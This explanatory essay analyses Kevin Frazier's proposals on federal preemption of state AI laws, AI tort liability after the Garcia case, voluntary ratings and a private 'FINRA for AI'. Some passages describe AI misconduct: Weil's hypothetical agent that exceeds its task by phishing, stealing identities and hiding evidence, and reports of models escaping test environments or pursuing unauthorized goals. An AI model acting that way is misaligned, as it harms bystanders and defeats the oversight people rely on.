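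He argues mainly from history. Cities regulated electricity first, and states began to take over in 1907. Courts then struck down state rules on interstate sales, and in 1935 Congress gave a federal agency control of interstate transmission and wholesale sales but left sales to ordinary customers with the states. Bullock doubts that anyone could have divided authority this way in the first years of electric power, before engineers could send electricity over long distances. He thinks Congress knows as little about where AI is going as anyone knew then about the future of electric power.

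Bullock mainly criticizes the 2025 moratorium and does not discuss Frazier's draft, which avoids some of the moratorium's faults by leaving regulation of AI use to the states and lasting three years instead of ten. Bullock thinks even three years may be too long, since ChatGPT had not yet come out three years before he wrote. His point about incentives applies fully to Frazier's plan. Once Congress has blocked state laws, companies have what they wanted, and supporters of federal safety rules have little left to trade. Frazier's expiry date would restore some of the pressure on companies to accept federal rules, but less than it would if the old state laws then came back into force.

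Bullock accepts that under his approach some bad state laws will take effect before Congress acts. He expects Congress to learn from them what it needs to preempt. There may not be many of these bad laws. CCIA, which favors preemption, counted 131 state AI bills that became law in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### What the president and Congress have tried

In November 2025 President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" on AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On December 11 he signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

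An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this objection within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Frazier's draft relies on Congress's constitutional powers, not the president's. In January 2026, he and Antoine Langrée wrote about the order and asked which state laws were open to challenge in court. The order could still matter a great deal if judges accept Frazier's constitutional argument.

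That has not happened so far. By June 2026 the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law may implicitly preempt laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

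On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework of legislative recommendations for Congress that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Frazier's draft sets no national standard for developers to meet, so it would burden them even less.

In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill much closer to Frazier's proposal. Their Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, but not general laws or laws on the use of AI. The preemption would have lasted three years, as Frazier proposed. They did not necessarily borrow from him, since the policy writer Dean Ball had also proposed a three-year limit and the distinction between development and use was common by then.

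The two drafts differ most in what Congress would do itself. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework, hire a licensed outside auditor and report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were at risk. Fines could reach $1 million a day. State attorneys general could sue to enforce these rules, a role that Frazier's draft does not give states. Groups representing industry, labor and civil society opposed Obernolte's draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

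Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The bill creates federal duties in those same areas, so it comes close to what Bullock recommended. It would also let the secretary of commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). Frazier's draft would not give any federal official that power.

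Since then the bill has moved further from Frazier's position. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. California, New York and Illinois could then go beyond the federal rules, and the strictest state could still set the rules for everyone, which Frazier wants to prevent. Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November.

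At the start of December 2026, Congress still had not passed a law preempting state AI laws. Democrats take over the House in January, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to start again. Jung, of the policy group TechFreedom, thinks preemption will need a bipartisan compromise. If so, Congress is unlikely to pass a bill like Frazier's, which offers supporters of regulation almost nothing at the federal level.

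### What communities with data centers are owed

Frazier has since argued, in his essay *Will AI Pass the Kayla Test?*, that if the country's AI industry depends on the land and water of working-class communities, those communities should receive compensation and a real say in where the technology goes. The essay is named after Kayla, a Lyft driver in Morgantown, West Virginia, who talked about data centers, her family's land and her children's job prospects when asked about AI. West Virginia has one of the lowest rates of AI adoption in the country and one of the fastest-growing concentrations of AI infrastructure, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on the Kayla Test* (2026).

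Frazier would have a national commission treat data centers as a national project and compensate the places that host them. An AI Literacy Corps would send underemployed young Americans to the communities that AI serves least. Another commission, modeled on the US Industrial Commission of 1898, would help Congress turn public frustration into considered legislation. He presents these proposals as a trade in which AI companies accept "concrete obligations" in return for legitimacy and more predictable rules.

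AI developers would also have to do much more under the essay's proposals than under the UNITE-AI draft. Frazier wants a democratic process for choosing the values that steer frontier models, and a standard form, somewhat like a nutrition label, on which companies would disclose those values. States would run the disclosure system, and using a single form would avoid 50 different sets of paperwork. But a company builds values into a model largely through training, which Frazier otherwise doesn't want states to regulate. If states can require a lab to disclose those values, his objection to state laws on safety disclosures becomes even harder to defend.

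## How would Frazier deal with harm caused by AI?

Frazier would let people harmed by AI sue under the laws that apply to any other product, but he would stop states from creating special liability for developing advanced models. To prevent harm, he would rely mainly on private bodies to test and rate AI systems. In 2026 he proposed that federal agencies supervise some of those bodies.

### The Garcia lawsuit

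Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users chat with fictional characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that the app had no way to protect her son or alert an adult when he confided suicidal thoughts.

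She sued mainly under tort law, which lets people seek compensation from those who wrongfully harm them. To win on negligence, she had to prove that the company had not taken reasonable care, for example by leaving out safeguards that a sensible developer would have included. To win on strict liability, she had to prove that a defect in the product caused the death, however careful the company had been. Some lawmakers would give companies a safe harbor, which protects any company that meets a stated standard. With that protection, Character.AI might have defeated the suit by showing that an approved auditor had certified its app.

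Strict product liability applies only to products, and it was unclear whether a chatbot app was one. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in it rather than "ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

Garcia's case did not reach a jury because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on terms that the court papers did not disclose (Associated Press, 2026). The court dismissed her suit and gave the two sides 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The settlement was still pending in late February, when lawyers were disputing fees (Law360, *Garcia v. Character Technologies,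 Inc. et al*).

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would shut down the platform if it found no suitable buyer. On November 4, a court approved the bidding rules for the sale, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

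### Why Frazier thinks liability is premature

Frazier wrote about the suit soon after Conway's ruling, in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). He calls such suits "unquestionably warranted" and says tort law has often adapted to new technology, but he opposes using it as the main way to regulate AI. People have not yet agreed on what a careful AI developer does, so judges without much technical knowledge would have to decide. Their rulings could change AI development in ways they did not intend. State attorneys general also lack that expertise, and there are too few qualified auditors to check the labs' work.

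He also expects states to disagree about what counts as an "unreasonable risk" and which companies must guard against it. Those differences would add to the patchwork of state laws, which he thinks burdens small firms most. Some companies might produce a lot of paperwork without making their products safer.

Frazier is right that an early ruling can have wide effects. But courts have long used expert witnesses to decide cases about drugs and aircraft, and those cases helped establish what careful companies do. Some free-market writers trust courts more than he does. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) praises judges' record of applying general principles to new technologies and says industry is less likely to capture courts than legislatures or agencies. Frazier would prefer clear federal rules, but the moratorium then before Congress contained none. He concedes that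 without such rules, suits like Garcia's will probably decide how the law treats AI harms.

### Rhode Island's bill and the phishing agent

Frazier cites Rhode Island's S 358, a bill pending in the state senate when he wrote, as one example of a troubling state proposal. It would let people sue a model's developer if the model injured them while someone else was using it. They could win if a human who did the same thing would have been liable. Frazier objects that developers might have to pay even after taking considerable care.

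The bill also includes a presumption about mental states. Some torts, such as fraud, depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. If a jury would infer from a person's conduct that the person meant to deceive, the bill requires the jury to infer the same about an AI system, unless the developer can rebut it. Frazier says this would make it much easier for plaintiffs to win, since models are opaque and intent is hard to prove even in humans. But that difficulty is also a good reason for the presumption, as victims could otherwise lose simply because nobody can show what an AI system intended.

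Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who helped design the bill, replied eight days later in *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025). He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails and steals people's identities as the easiest way to do this, and it hides the evidence. The user did not ask for this and could not have prevented or discovered it by taking reasonable care. Under existing Rhode Island law, the victims would have to name a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have protected them. They might be unable to do so, in which case nobody would have to compensate them.

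Under S 358, the victims would have to prove that a human would have committed a tort by sending the emails. They would also have to prove that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the thefts or could reasonably have foreseen them. Frazier does not mention this second condition, which makes the bill narrower than he suggests. If the user had asked for phishing emails, for example, the bill would not make the developer pay.

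The bill would probably not have helped Garcia either, because her son was using the app himself. Weil is more concerned about bystanders, such as phishing victims, because they aren't customers who can switch to a competitor if they're unhappy.

Weil also thinks negligence law requires too little of developers. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a lab used well-established safety methods but not whether it should have built such a system at all. Under strict liability, the lab would have to consider that question, because it would pay for the harm even if it hadn't been negligent.

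This answers much of Frazier's worry about expertise. A jury can recognize phishing as fraud without knowing how the lab trained the agent, and legislators don't have to agree on how dangerous AI is before they pass the law. But a company can pay for harm only up to the limit of its assets and insurance. Character Technologies' bankruptcy shows that a developer may not have much money left when victims need it, and a catastrophe could cost more than even a large lab is worth. Weil notes that a federal law could combine liability with insurance requirements.

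John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern quoted in JURIST, argues that strict liability compensates visible harm but may keep people from using systems that do far more good than harm. He has a point, since a developer would pay for all the harm its model wrongfully did but earn only part of the value it created. Weil answers that if AI is as promising as he and Frazier believe, companies will still have strong reasons to invest. Neither McGinnis nor Weil offers figures, so it is hard to tell how much useful work such a law would prevent.

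### Does strict liability avoid a patchwork?

Weil claims that strict liability laws "avoid patchwork problems entirely" because they do not tell companies which precautions to take. A company has the same reason to make its systems safer wherever it operates.

Weil is right that two such laws could not impose contradictory requirements on a lab. The lab could sell the same model in both states and pay for whatever harm it caused. But the laws could still differ in which models and injuries they cover, how much a jury may award, and who pays when one company builds a model and another modifies it. S 358 relies on ordinary tort law to decide what counts as wrongdoing, and that also varies somewhat between states. Companies and their insurers would have to keep track of these differences, so Weil's "entirely" is too strong.

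Frazier also worries that one state will set policy for the whole country, which strict liability is less likely to cause than a rule about training. Rhode Island has about a third of one percent of the US population. If only Rhode Island passed the bill and harm fell evenly across the country, a developer would have to compensate roughly one victim in 300. A Rhode Island rule about training would change the model for everyone, assuming the developer obeyed it. California's liability law would have more influence, but still roughly in proportion to the harm its residents suffered.

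By the same arithmetic, a small state acting alone would give labs little reason to change. Weil accepts that there is a case for a federal liability law. He objected to the moratorium because it would have displaced state laws without replacing them with any federal liability.

### What Frazier would keep, and safe harbors

Frazier's draft bill, the UNITE-AI Act, would leave general product liability laws in force but preempt state laws "imposing liabilities" on the development of advanced models. Under the bill, Garcia could probably still have sued, but Rhode Island probably could not have enforced S 358, because it singles out AI developers. During the three years of preemption, the victims of Weil's phishing agent would have had to prove negligence or persuade a court that the model was a defective product.

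This is hard to reconcile with what Frazier had written three months earlier, when he doubted that judges knew enough to set standards for AI. His draft would leave judges to set those standards case by case and stop legislatures from giving judges clearer rules. If a state's highest court extended its general product law to make AI developers strictly liable, the draft would probably let the ruling stand, but it would stop the state's legislature from writing the same rule into a law about AI models.

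In its March 2026 framework, the White House asks Congress to protect developers in a different way, by stopping states from penalizing them when someone else uses their models to break the law. This would matter most when a criminal uses a model to write phishing emails and the victims say the developer should have made it refuse. It would not clearly cover Weil's example, because the user in it did nothing unlawful.

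Frazier is more open to safe harbors. He cites California's SB 813, a proposal to shield AI developers from liability claims if they complied with third-party standards, even if those standards were not law. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* similarly suggests that a state could authorize private certifiers to give companies protection from tort suits. In an essay for ProMarket, Frazier says certification would also reduce developers' liability risk, but he doesn't say whether the law would guarantee this or a certificate would merely help in court.

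A safe harbor gives companies a reason to accept outside checks, but it can leave victims uncompensated if the standard is poor. If a certifier had approved Weil's agent and it stole people's identities anyway, the victims might get nothing. Safe harbors also need someone to decide what a careful developer does. Frazier thinks it is too early for judges to decide this, and he writes in his AI Frontiers essay that there is no consensus on who should set the standards.

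### Markets, sandboxes and ratings

In The Regulatory Review's *The Case for Private AI Governance*, Frazier argues that companies may be better than states at testing policy. Competing companies can adopt different rules on matters such as data sharing, and customers can choose the rules they prefer. Even a small startup may have more users than Wyoming has residents, and it can measure how well a rule works and change it quickly. State rules can be expensive for such firms. Frazier says legal fees for even a small task like updating a privacy policy can use up about 10% of a startup's monthly budget.

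He admits that this depends on a healthy market and that companies may hide what they learn, especially if a safeguard helps the public but hurts the business. He therefore favors regulatory sandboxes, which let a company sell a new product under flexible oversight. The company shares more information with the government and faces lighter consequences for certain harms.

Customer choice does little to protect the people Weil worries about, since the victims of a phishing agent are not its developer's customers. Customers also can't easily tell whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and they have only a few frontier labs to choose from. A sandbox would at least give regulators more information. But if the lighter consequences included protection from lawsuits, victims could be worse off.

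In a ProMarket essay, Frazier proposes a voluntary rating system for AI, like the one for movies. In the 1960s, local theaters enforced vague and differing moral codes, and the film industry responded with national ratings. AI developers could submit their systems to independent evaluators and receive labels such as "child-safe" or "mental-health appropriate". A council of developers, state regulators, consumer advocates and others would govern the system, with members serving staggered terms so that no group could take it over.

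State attorneys general would go after companies that lied about their ratings. They can already do this under consumer protection law, and Frazier cites the Texas attorney general's settlement with the AI company Pieces Technology after an investigation into its accuracy claims. In *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI*, Frazier (2026) warns that consumers could face fraud and abuse with few remedies if regulation comes too late.

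An independent rating might have helped in a case like Garcia's. She says the company marketed Character.AI as safe for children aged 12 and over, and an outside evaluator might have disagreed. But every viewer sees the same movie, while a chatbot writes new replies for each user. To call a chatbot "child-safe", an evaluator would have to predict how it would treat a troubled teenager over months of private conversation. Frazier would update the ratings as models change, but that doesn't solve this problem. A company that expected a bad rating could also decline to take part, though Frazier thinks parents' demand for rated products would encourage companies to join.

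### A FINRA for AI

In 2026 Frazier took up a stronger form of private oversight for the most dangerous models. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. The industry pays for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that on July 14 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a similar body for frontier AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an AI regulator of this kind that would report to the SEC, according to Lawfare.

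Frazier responded in August with a paper, *Move Fast and Delegate Things*. Its abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), lists risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, mass surveillance and models that escape their test environments. He thinks current safeguards against these risks are inadequate, and cites British government tests in which frontier models pursued long-term goals in unauthorized ways.

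In the abstract, Frazier also explains why he doubts that government could handle the job alone. Agencies know less about AI than the labs do, and their procedures are too slow or too arbitrary for a technology that changes this fast. They are also poorly suited to making the large investments needed for research on testing models. Frazier adds that other countries may trust an independent evaluator more than one run solely by the US government. These reasons favor audited self-regulation, in which a private expert body oversees an industry and the government supervises that body. But he warns that such arrangements have repeatedly failed and face constitutional barriers.

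In *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) fears that a private AI regulator would turn into a federal agency in all but name, with the delays it was supposed to avoid. His example is the stock exchanges, which Congress left largely to govern themselves in 1934. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. The exchanges' self-regulation proved inadequate, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over their rules and disciplinary decisions.

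The Constitution supports the same conclusion, because Congress generally cannot give private parties coercive power without government supervision. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage of the litigation that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track process to expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expulsion can put a brokerage out of business, and a private body that could block a model's release would have similar power over a lab. Closer supervision would ease the legal problem but slow decisions. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF 2026) objects to FINRA itself, because the people who enforce securities law there are not appointed as officers in the way the Constitution requires.

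Frazier would divide the work among several smaller private bodies. One for cybersecurity might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. They would audit labs and develop tests, while decisions to punish a lab or stop a release would stay with a federal agency or take effect only after a prompt independent review. Congress would set deadlines for those reviews and decide whether labs could release their models with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

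Splitting up the regulator would keep any one private body from becoming too powerful, but it may not keep the labs from controlling the bodies that test them. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* points out that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an AI version might start with only a handful of labs. Evaluators competing for those few customers would have a reason to go easy on them. Frazier sees the danger of a race toward weaker standards, so he would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, decide which models the system covers and set a minimum level of testing.

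In a Cato Institute post, Frazier proposes that federal officials set minimum standards for testing frontier models and, if necessary, keep a model off the market. This is a large change from the UNITE-AI draft, which expressly denied NIST any general power to regulate AI development. The post does not address whether someone harmed by a model that had passed its tests could still sue the developer.
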